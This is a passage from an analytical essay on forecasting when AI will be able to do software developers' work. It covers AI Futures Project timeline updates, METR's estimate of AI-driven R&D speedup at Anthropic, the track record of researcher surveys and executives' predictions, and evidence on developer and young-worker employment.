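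Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published. He accepted some of it and agreed to remove one of the forecast's arguments, but still disagreed about method. He also revised the model to add uncertainty about the 10%. His May 2025 revisions, which responded to feedback more generally, moved the median from 2027 to 2029 for the time-horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 for the other method. The physicist thought most of the objections still applied. They matter less now that the project prefers to use uplift, because a forecast based on uplift depends much less on how sharply the curve bends.

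### How the dates moved

The project's medians for Automated Coder have moved both earlier and later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder had been 2030. When the project released its new model in December 2025, his median for Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone, was early 2032.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
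| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the large shift in the spring. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon suite, and new models were keeping up with the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This last change was a judgement about the milestone based on how one model felt to use, which illustrates why the forecasters wanted a better measure.

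In August the forecasters clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government or company deliberately slowing it down. The real-world median date is therefore later for anyone who thinks such a slowdown is reasonably likely.

The August medians are more than two years apart, and the ranges differ even more. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ends in April 2030, Halstead's in January 2050 and Lifland's in October 2070. Halstead thought the model overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland added time for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. He had also added time in 2025, when his model's median for the superhuman coder was at one stage December 2028 and his own was 2030. He now thinks his own looks more accurate.

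The three forecasters nearly agree on the 10% date, which Kokotajlo and Halstead put at January 2027 and Lifland at June 2027. The choice between them hardly matters for a student or company that would lose most from an early arrival.

### How AI 2027's predictions turned out

The scenario contained many numerical predictions, so its forecasters could compare them with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that progress had been at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the project's estimate was 70% to 90%.

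The results varied a lot by measure. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The result for time horizons depends on the baseline. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the project's published curve, which contained an error. How to average these results is partly a matter of judgement. In February, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%.

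A post on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, by the project's own estimate, and that the overall 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI Futures Project explained that it made the prediction before METR published the slowdown experiment, and so started from too high an estimate of uplift in early 2025. By late 2025, uplift was about where the forecasters had thought it was at the beginning of the year. The project felt that this made the grading arguably unfair. This is a reasonable defence of the predicted growth rate, but it also means that the forecasters' estimate of current uplift, the quantity they now prefer to extrapolate, was off by roughly a year.

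Kokotajlo also checks his dates against the grading. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Surveys and experiments measure individual engineers. In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure how fast engineers' combined work was improving an AI company's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the project. They examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

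METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

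METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic made its redactions to avoid helping competitors, but because of them readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

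Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the finding also applies only to well-specified tasks. METR could not rule out that progress on messier work had sped up less. It also understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might soon change.

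Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that the company has already crossed it, while Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it might cross it imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

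### The November update

Within a week of METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (One simple way to get this is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) In August, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. On this measure, Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

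Making progress 1.7 times as fast takes more than making engineers 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance does not increase as much. If METR is right, coding uplift at Anthropic is probably well above 2. But the same arithmetic gives an AI-driven speedup of only 1.3 when applied to the 1.4 that METR found when it included other companies' models.

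All the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development down. This milestone differs from Automated Coder, so these dates are not directly comparable with the August ones. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI automates coding before it automates research as a whole. If the real order is the same, the update implies that Automated Coder will probably arrive by the end of 2027. The condition about slowing down has become harder to ignore since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down.

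The forecasters' earliest date for the superhuman researcher, February 2027, is the median across only those runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Such runs were rare. Because the model gave the current speedup such a low probability, its forecast for the next three months is not strong evidence. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in a typical run that reached 1.7 by November.

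The forecasters' simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July and December 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, came from extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI multiplies their labour, the method closest to the simple uplift model. The forecasters note that even this date could be too early if staff exaggerate, or too late if growth is faster than exponential.

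## Weighing surveys and executives' predictions

The AI Futures Project publishes its models, so a reader can change one number and see how far the forecast date moves. Most of the forecasts people quote have no model behind them and are either AI researchers' survey answers or remarks by the heads of technology companies. To judge these forecasts, a reader needs to know exactly what they predict and how similar predictions have turned out.

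### What AI researchers predicted about coding

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It asks people who recently published at leading machine-learning conferences when AI will reach various milestones. It received answers from 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. In the later rounds, a task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

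The oldest coding milestone is modest. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked when AI would "write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", a standard method of sorting a list. The AI would get only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of quicksort at work. The median answer was 8.2 years, or 2024, though only 36 people answered.

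In 2022, the median for the same milestone was 2025. But Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judges that AI had reached it in 2021, the year OpenAI released its paper on Codex. The 2016 respondents were therefore about three years too late, and the 2022 respondents predicted something that had already happened. (Alexander gives the 2016 median as 2026, probably because he combined the answers differently.)

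The 2023 survey added a milestone much closer to the tool-hire website. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the AI would receive "a set of specifications" and have to "build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing". The site needed a front end, a back end and secure payments, and the AI had to work "without more input from humans". The median forecast was 2028.

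Another new milestone was finding and fixing a security flaw in an open-source project with over 100,000 users, given a one-sentence description of the task. Respondents expected AI to do this later than the payment website, and later than any other task they thought was less than ten years away.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | 2023 median | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable sorting routine | 2024 | 2025 | Sooner than any other task | 2021 |
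| Website that takes payments | Not asked | Not asked | 2028 | Probably by 2026, if half of attempts may fail |
| Security fix in a popular project | Not asked | Not asked | Between 2028 and 2033 | Probably by 2026 |

The last two entries in the final column are estimates. The payment-website question didn't specify a success rate or a judge, so a single working site might be enough. The strongest models on Replit's ViBench deliver a fully working web product in up to 65% of builds, which suggests that AI reached a loose version of the milestone about two years early. A version that required 80% of sites to pass a customer's QA would still be unresolved. The estimate for the security milestone is based on Anthropic's verification project, in which Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs, though some may not have been security flaws in popular software.

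### How good the researchers' record is

Alexander graded the 2016 survey in 2023 and found it impressive. Of the milestones he could check against the forecast, the researchers had dated six too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not.

The 2022 survey did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none later. That count partly reflects timing, because Alexander graded the survey when it was less than a year old, and almost any milestone reached by then was bound to be early. The more serious problem is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Good forecasters would average at most about three such surprises across 32 milestones. The surprises were not independent, though,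 since ChatGPT alone met five of the milestones three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that respondents partly choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the date of the survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept their original dates. A forecaster should therefore read "five years" in such a survey partly as a statement that the task sounds moderately hard.

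The same people's forecasts also did not necessarily become more accurate over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task had moved from 2062 to 2076.

The respondents were also mostly researchers, not people who build or buy software. In 2023, the share of people working in industry was only 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. A survey of software testers might be more informative about passing QA, even if testers know less about where AI research is going.

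### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts has asked some survey respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they have always been more than sixty years apart.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
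|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These are the dates by which the combined forecast reaches 50%. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

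Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several explanations in their preprint of the 2023 results. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work, or imagined employers replacing people, although the question told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

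*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND with text drafted mostly by language models, wrongly describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey didn't ask about deployment, so that requirement doesn't explain the gap.

Researchers gave even odder answers about their own profession. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America predicted that machines would be able to do every task in 74 years, but an AI researcher's job in about 124 years. In 2023, when respondents named a job likely to be among the last that machines could fully take over, the most common category was computing and mathematics. They may know better than anyone how hard that work is. But people also tend to see the difficulties in their own job more clearly than in other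 people's, so I would not treat this as strong evidence that software will be one of the last occupations to be automated.

Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half the respondents in which year the chance of each milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely each milestone was by certain years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second group's. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

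These opinions are also older than a citation may suggest. The researchers gave them in October 2023, before coding agents were in general use, but the preprint appeared in January 2024 and the journal version in October 2025.

### Executives' predictions

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He also thought AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). He expected programmers to keep setting the goals and conditions, at least for a while. Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

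Both predictions were wrong for the software industry as a whole. Even in mid-2026, developers in JetBrains' survey said agents wrote slightly less than half of their code. Amodei's prediction was closer to the truth within Anthropic. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, judges that the 90% prediction had not come true but that AI probably wrote most of the code Anthropic's staff committed to its projects. Yet the staff reported that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster.

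Both can be true. Suppose a team still writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, and its agents add 9,000 lines of throwaway scripts and extra tests. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the developers have as much to write as before. The share of code AI writes also doesn't determine whether it passes QA, because the customer judges the finished product. If AI wrote 90% of the tool-hire website but a person had to write the code that charges the card, the AI would have failed the acceptance test.

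Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, disagreed with Amodei the same week and suggested 20% to 30% of code. He gave no deadline, so his prediction is hard to score. His figure may have been about right for 2025, when Google said AI produced over a quarter of its new code, but it was too low by the middle of 2026.

Both men had commercial reasons to favor their own predictions. Anthropic sells coding models, and a high figure is good advertising for them. IBM sells the work of a large technical staff, and Krishna was arguing that AI would make programmers more productive and help their employers grow. These interests are a reason to check both predictions carefully, but they don't show which was right.

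Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a claim closer to the QA threshold in January 2025, when he told investors that an AI agent would have the abilities of "a good mid-level engineer" that year. He named no test, but his prediction appears to have been wrong, because Manifold's question about whether AI could do the job of an entry-level coder, a lower standard, resolved NO in January 2026. Meta was also trying to build such an agent, and Zuckerberg hoped Meta would be first.

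It is too early to judge Anthropic's boldest prediction. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Its co-founder Jack Clark repeated roughly this view in September. Redwood Research made the prediction checkable by spelling out that powerful AI should be able to automate AI research almost completely, along with most white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI obviously cannot do these things by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

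Redwood Research gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance and worked out what should happen first if it were right. By September 2026, AI would be making research engineers about five times as fast and completing most engineering tasks that take people many months. METR measured a time horizon of 27 hours in November, so progress is well behind that schedule. But Redwood Research had expected only about 16 hours by the end of 2026, so its extrapolation was too slow. Anthropic will probably miss its date, but if it is off by a year or two, its prediction will still have been far more useful than the survey's forecast of 2047.

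### Panels of forecasters

Skilled forecasters might predict AI better than AI experts do. Alexander cites an analysis of Metaculus in which forecasters beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 0.88 points on 56 questions about AI and by 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions, so they had some skill at predicting AI, but less than at predicting other things. For software, the nearest equivalent to an expert panel is the group at FutureSearch. Their gap-by-gap reasons for expecting a superhuman coder to arrive late are more useful than their date, because a reader can check which gaps have since closed.

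In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the October 2023 survey as the latest large survey of experts. They conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to establish who is well calibrated. They also find that clearer definitions would remove only some of the disagreement, because people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

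They suggest agreeing in advance on events that should make planners reconsider a late forecast, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. Claude Opus 4.7 arguably did this when it rebuilt the biology toolkit, but someone with a late forecast could reply that the AI had a finished program to copy. To avoid that argument, planners would have to say beforehand what kind of project counts and who decides whether it is finished.

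### Putting forecasts in the same terms

Before comparing two predicted dates, a forecaster should write down what each assumes about the task, who judges the work, how reliable the AI must be and how much human help it gets. The table lists these assumptions for the predictions above and for one from the AI Futures Project, with the QA threshold in the first row.

| Forecast | Task | Judge | Reliability | Human help | Date |
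|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing QA | Business web application of about 10,000 lines | The client's QA | 80% of projects | Answers to questions; defect reports | To be estimated |
| Payment website (2023 survey) | Website built from specifications | Not stated | Not stated | None after the specifications | 2028 |
| Every task (2023 survey) | All human tasks | Not stated | Better than human workers | None | 2047 |
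| Amodei | Any code | Not stated | None | Unlimited | September 2025 |
| Zuckerberg | What a mid-level engineer can do | Not stated | About the engineer's | Not stated | 2025 |
| Powerful AI | Most intellectual work | Redwood Research's proposed check | Nobel-level or better | Clarifying questions | Early 2027 |
| Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) | An AI company's coding | Hypothetical comparison | Same overall progress | No human coders | November 2027 |

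Amodei's prediction can't be compared with the others, because no share of code corresponds to passing QA. The forecast for every task gives only a latest date for building a tool-hire website. Machines that can do every task can also build the website, so anyone whose median for every task is 2047 should have a median for the website no later than that, and probably much earlier.

The forecast for the payment website is close enough to adjust. Suppose respondents had in mind AI that succeeds half the time at building a site that passes automatic tests. The adjustments already made to METR's horizons for 80% reliability, the customer's testers and a round of repairs would then add roughly one year on the fast trend or two on the slow one. That moves the forecast from 2028 to 2029 or 2030.

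That forecast is from 2023, however, and AI seems to have reached the loose version by late 2026. Starting from there, the same adjustments give a date between late 2027 and late 2028 for simple websites. This range is earlier than the dates calculated from METR's tasks, as one would expect if such websites are easier for AI. The range could be too early if the specifications are poor or the site has to work with a customer's old systems.

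When several forecasts describe the same event, averaging their probabilities is better than averaging their dates. If one forecaster gives a 70% chance by the end of 2028 and another gives 30%, the average is 50%. This also works when a forecaster answers "never". Forecasters who rely on the same METR chart should get less combined weight than the same number of forecasters with separate evidence. Averaging dates for different events is misleading. For example, the midpoint of 2047 and 2116 is about 2081, which neither group of respondents gave for either event.

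## From a capability date to programmers' jobs

Suppose a forecaster's median date for AI to pass a customer's QA on simple business websites is the end of 2028. That date alone is not enough to predict whether a developer who builds such websites will still have a job in 2030. Labour displacement, meaning the loss of jobs or hiring because machines do work that people did, also depends on what the AI's work costs, who adopts it, who is responsible for its failures and how much more software people order once it is cheaper.

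### Between the test and the payroll

An AI that passes QA on the tool-hire website can replace the team that would have built the site. The analysts who wrote the 60 requirements still have work, and so do the people who will maintain the site, at least until AI passes maintenance tests too.

The AI must also cost less than the team. Running it is rarely the main expense. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit for $251. Epoch AI thought the job would take an engineer at least two weeks, and two weeks of work would cost $8,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. But Malo and colleagues list other costs for a customer who builds software instead of buying it: verifying it, moving existing work over to it, hosting and maintaining it, and the expected cost of failures. If checking the toolkit takes 60 hours at the same rate, whoever wrote it, the engineer's version costs $14,000 and the AI's about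 $6,250, which reduces the AI's saving from 97% to 55%.

Somebody also has to pay when the software fails. If the website has a 1% chance each year of exposing customers' card details, and that would cost the firm $500,000, the expected loss is $5,000 a year. A contractor might agree to bear some of that loss, but if the firm's own manager orders the site from an AI, the firm bears all of it unless the AI's supplier accepts a share. So the firm might keep paying a contractor to check and guarantee software that AI wrote. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that liability law and industry regulation already slow AI's effects, and that societies can choose to strengthen both.

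Developers at a software vendor can lose work to AI even if the vendor doesn't use it, because customers can build tools with coding agents instead of buying them. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses from 97 nations, in which 32% reported that their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with coding agents. Nobody measured how much spending this displaced, and purchased software has meanwhile grown as a share of US investment.

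Employers may also cut jobs before the AI works. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% of whom had made large cuts in headcount in anticipation of AI. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already introduced. Some jobs could therefore disappear before AI passes QA, so the capability date isn't a reliable earliest date for job losses.

### Who stands to lose work at each threshold

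Different thresholds affect different people:

| What AI can do | Whose work it mainly does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Write short functions or solve contest problems | Nobody's whole job | Almost everything |
| Make small changes that pass a maintainer's review | Junior developers who fix routine bugs | Larger projects; choosing and reviewing changes |
| Pass QA from a detailed specification | Developers who build what others have specified | Specifications, final testing, answering for failures |
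| Find defects as reliably as a firm's testers | Testers, starting with those who follow written scripts | Deciding which defects are acceptable |
| Pass QA from a manager's vague request | Analysts and most developers of that kind of software | Setting goals and accepting the result |
| Replace an AI company's engineers (Automated Coder) | Potentially most of the occupation | Whatever AI still does badly, or customers want a person to do |

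Many developers build to other people's specifications. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a paper by two US Federal Reserve economists, finds that at least a third of American coders work in computer systems design, an industry that mostly does contract work for other firms. Many of these coders presumably start from a client's requirements, the starting point assumed in the QA threshold.

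Narayanan and Kapoor note that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has for over two decades counted "programmers", who mainly implement, separately from software engineers, who do more of the job. Programmers earn much less, and their numbers have been shrinking. AI that passes QA from a specification would speed up this decline, so a forecaster should check which of the two occupations a prediction about "programmers" covers.

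The effect on testers' jobs is harder to predict. Firms may need more testers while AI writes code faster than anyone can check it, then far fewer once AI can find defects as well as people do. A forecast that treats coding and testing as a single capability will miss the years when AI can write code but can't yet test it that well.

### Output per developer and demand for software

Suppose developers spend 20% of their hours coding and 25% testing, though survey estimates of the real shares vary widely. If AI does all the coding instantly and nothing else changes, output per developer rises to at most 1/0.80, or 1.25, times its current level. If AI does the testing instantly too, 55% of the hours remain and output rises to at most 1.82 times its current level.

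Whether employment falls depends on how much more software customers buy when the price drops. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, e. If e is 0.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%, and if e is 1.5, it raises them by about 1.5%. Let A be the factor by which output per developer rises. If labour is the only cost and prices fall in proportion, the price drops to 1/A of its old level and customers buy A^e times as much software. Each unit of software needs only 1/A as much labour, so the new level of employment, as a multiple of the old one, is

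A^e × 1/A = A^(e − 1)

| What AI takes over | A | Jobs if e = 0.5 | Jobs if e = 1 | Jobs if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.25 | 11% fall | No change | 12% rise |
| Coding and testing | 1.82 | 26% fall | No change | 35% rise |

In this model, the elasticity determines whether employment rises or falls, and AI's abilities determine by how much. A forecaster could correctly predict the month when AI will pass QA and still be wrong about the direction of the change.

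The economist Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, thinks demand for software is elastic enough for employment to rise even as developers become more productive. US software output has grown by about 9.3% a year after inflation. Output per developer grew more slowly, by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, so firms kept needing more developers.

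Dividing the growth in output by the growth in output per developer gives an apparent elasticity of about 1.6 to 2.4. That is probably too high, because smartphones, the web and a growing economy would have increased demand even if prices had stayed the same. If they account for half the growth in output, the elasticity is about 0.8 to 1.2, and AI could either increase or reduce the number of programming jobs.

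The elasticity can also fall over time. Bessen describes how machines drastically cut the labour needed to make cloth in the 19th century, yet textile employment grew for decades because people bought so much more cloth as it became cheaper. By the middle of the 20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer increased demand much. Narayanan and Kapoor believe software is nowhere near that point, since nearly all office work benefits from it and a modern car already runs about 100 million lines of code. However, Malo and colleagues report that Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in software marketplaces but no corresponding rise in total use.

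### Where the formula goes wrong

Labour is only part of the price of software. Suppose it makes up 60%, and the rest is hosting, marketing, AI fees and profit. If AI takes over coding and testing, each unit of software needs 45% less labour, but the price falls only to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.55, or 73% of its old level. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 60% more software and employment falls by 12%, whereas the simple formula gives a 35% rise. Under these assumptions, the elasticity would have to be about 1.9 to keep employment level. Employment also falls short of the simple formula's result if software companies keep the savings as profit instead of cutting prices.

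The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking takes 10% of the original hours, 65% of the hours remain and output per developer rises to 1.54 times its original level, not 1.82. The predicted change in jobs is then smaller, at a 19% fall if demand responds weakly (e = 0.5) or a 24% rise if it responds strongly (e = 1.5).

The formula breaks down as the share of hours done by people approaches zero. If people still do 5% of the hours, output per developer rises 20-fold, and an elasticity of 1.5 implies about 4.5 times as many developers. That figure is not a serious prediction, because no market would keep the same elasticity through a 20-fold price cut. If people do none of the hours, there are no developers at any elasticity. High demand protects jobs only while the work still needs people, so an optimist who relies on elastic demand should also explain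 which hours AI will leave to people, and why.

### Checking as a limit on output

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineers' work into three steps: deciding what to build, building it (designing the program and writing the code), and delivering it, which includes testing it and being accountable for the result. They argue that AI has greatly shortened the second step but hardly changed the other two. Their main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

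Those two figures are consistent with programmers having spent a modest part of their time writing code. If coding became eight times as fast and total output rose by 30%, coding originally took about 26% of the time. This is only a rough check, since AI often writes more lines than a task needs.

A team with limited time for reviews shows the same pattern. Suppose it used to write 30 changes a week and could review 40. With agents it writes 240, but it can still release only 40, a third more than before. To release 80, it needs twice as many reviewers or an AI that can review changes reliably.

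Much of what agents write also needs correction. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions shared by open-source developers. Only 44% of the agents' code survived into the developers' saved changes. When developers let the agent write code without reviewing it, their changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human-only work. These developers volunteered, so they may not be typical. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from about 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while their trust in the output fell.

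Narayanan and Kapoor say that better AI alone will not remove these limits, because people will still have to decide what to build and answer for the result. But they also say that firms must check code because today's AI is so unreliable, and unreliability is a limit on capability. If AI passed QA as often as human teams did, firms would have less reason to check every delivery so closely. Somebody would still be accountable, but one person could answer for much more software. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who moves loads that once took many labourers.

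### Total employment since 2022

Bessen counts a record 2.5 million US software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ADP Research, part of a large payroll company, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. The two findings probably differ because of their data as well as their dates, since ADP uses its own clients' payrolls. Neither figure shows that employment has collapsed since coding agents spread in 2025.

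Crane and Soto asked how many coders there would have been without AI. They used a monthly government survey of households and defined coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, who made up about 3.7% of American workers. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards.

Some of that slowdown might reflect trouble in the technology industry, which would also have affected its accountants and sales staff. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders as it grew or shrank. Even with this adjustment, annual growth in the number of coders was about 3 percentage points lower after ChatGPT's release. Over three years, that comes to roughly 500,000 jobs. A comparison group of occupations that use AI least showed no consistent slowdown.

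Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many people who would have been coders found other work, sometimes using the same skills. Their estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When they made the group about 25% larger or smaller, roughly half the results lost statistical significance. A 2022 change in US tax law also made software development more expensive for employers, and nobody has fully separated its effect from AI's.

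Neither Bessen nor Crane and Soto report employment of testers separately. Those figures would help show whether faster coding is creating more checking work or AI is already doing that work.

### Young workers

AI's effects on hiring should appear first among people looking for their first job. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to a Stanford payroll study first released in August 2025 and quoted in a newsletter by Sivan.

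The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million workers at firms that use the payroll provider ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). In the July 2025 data, the gap was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

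Employers caused the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers' employment declined most in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not decline in the same way where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

The 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, including customer service, not just developers. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the results, so a slump in technology hiring is unlikely to explain them. For the same reason, the figure is weak evidence about software jobs.

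*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US on a still broader group, US white-collar workers. The report finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend predicts, or about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report also attributes the shortfall to people whom employers never hired. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average. This decline is real but much smaller than the headline suggests. The 1.5 million figure also depends on extending a pre-pandemic trend.

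### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The main difficulty with all of this evidence is separating ChatGPT's effects from those of other events around the time of its release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and technology companies had just finished a hiring spree. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that AI could do very little in 2022. It cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the first rate rise but before ChatGPT's release.

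Job advertisements fit this explanation. Crane and Soto note that postings for software developers on the website Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, when AI was still poor at programming, and have been mostly flat since 2024. Employment at software publishers grew by about 10% a year during the pandemic and has barely grown since. By 2025, employment in the industries with the most coders was about where it would have been if pre-pandemic growth had continued. This suggests that much of the slump was a return to normal after over-hiring.

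Other evidence points to AI. Coders' employment fell clearly behind that of their industries only from mid-2024. Among young workers, the position of the occupations most exposed to AI had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, so a simple reversal of the pandemic boom should have ended there. Instead, these occupations fell about another 17 percentage points behind. The decline continued after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations stayed at about 18 points. But their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss part of the effect on office jobs.

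Education makes more difference, as adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap from 18 points to 9. If graduates did worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, then 9 is the better estimate. If AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect and 18 is closer. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in their payroll data.

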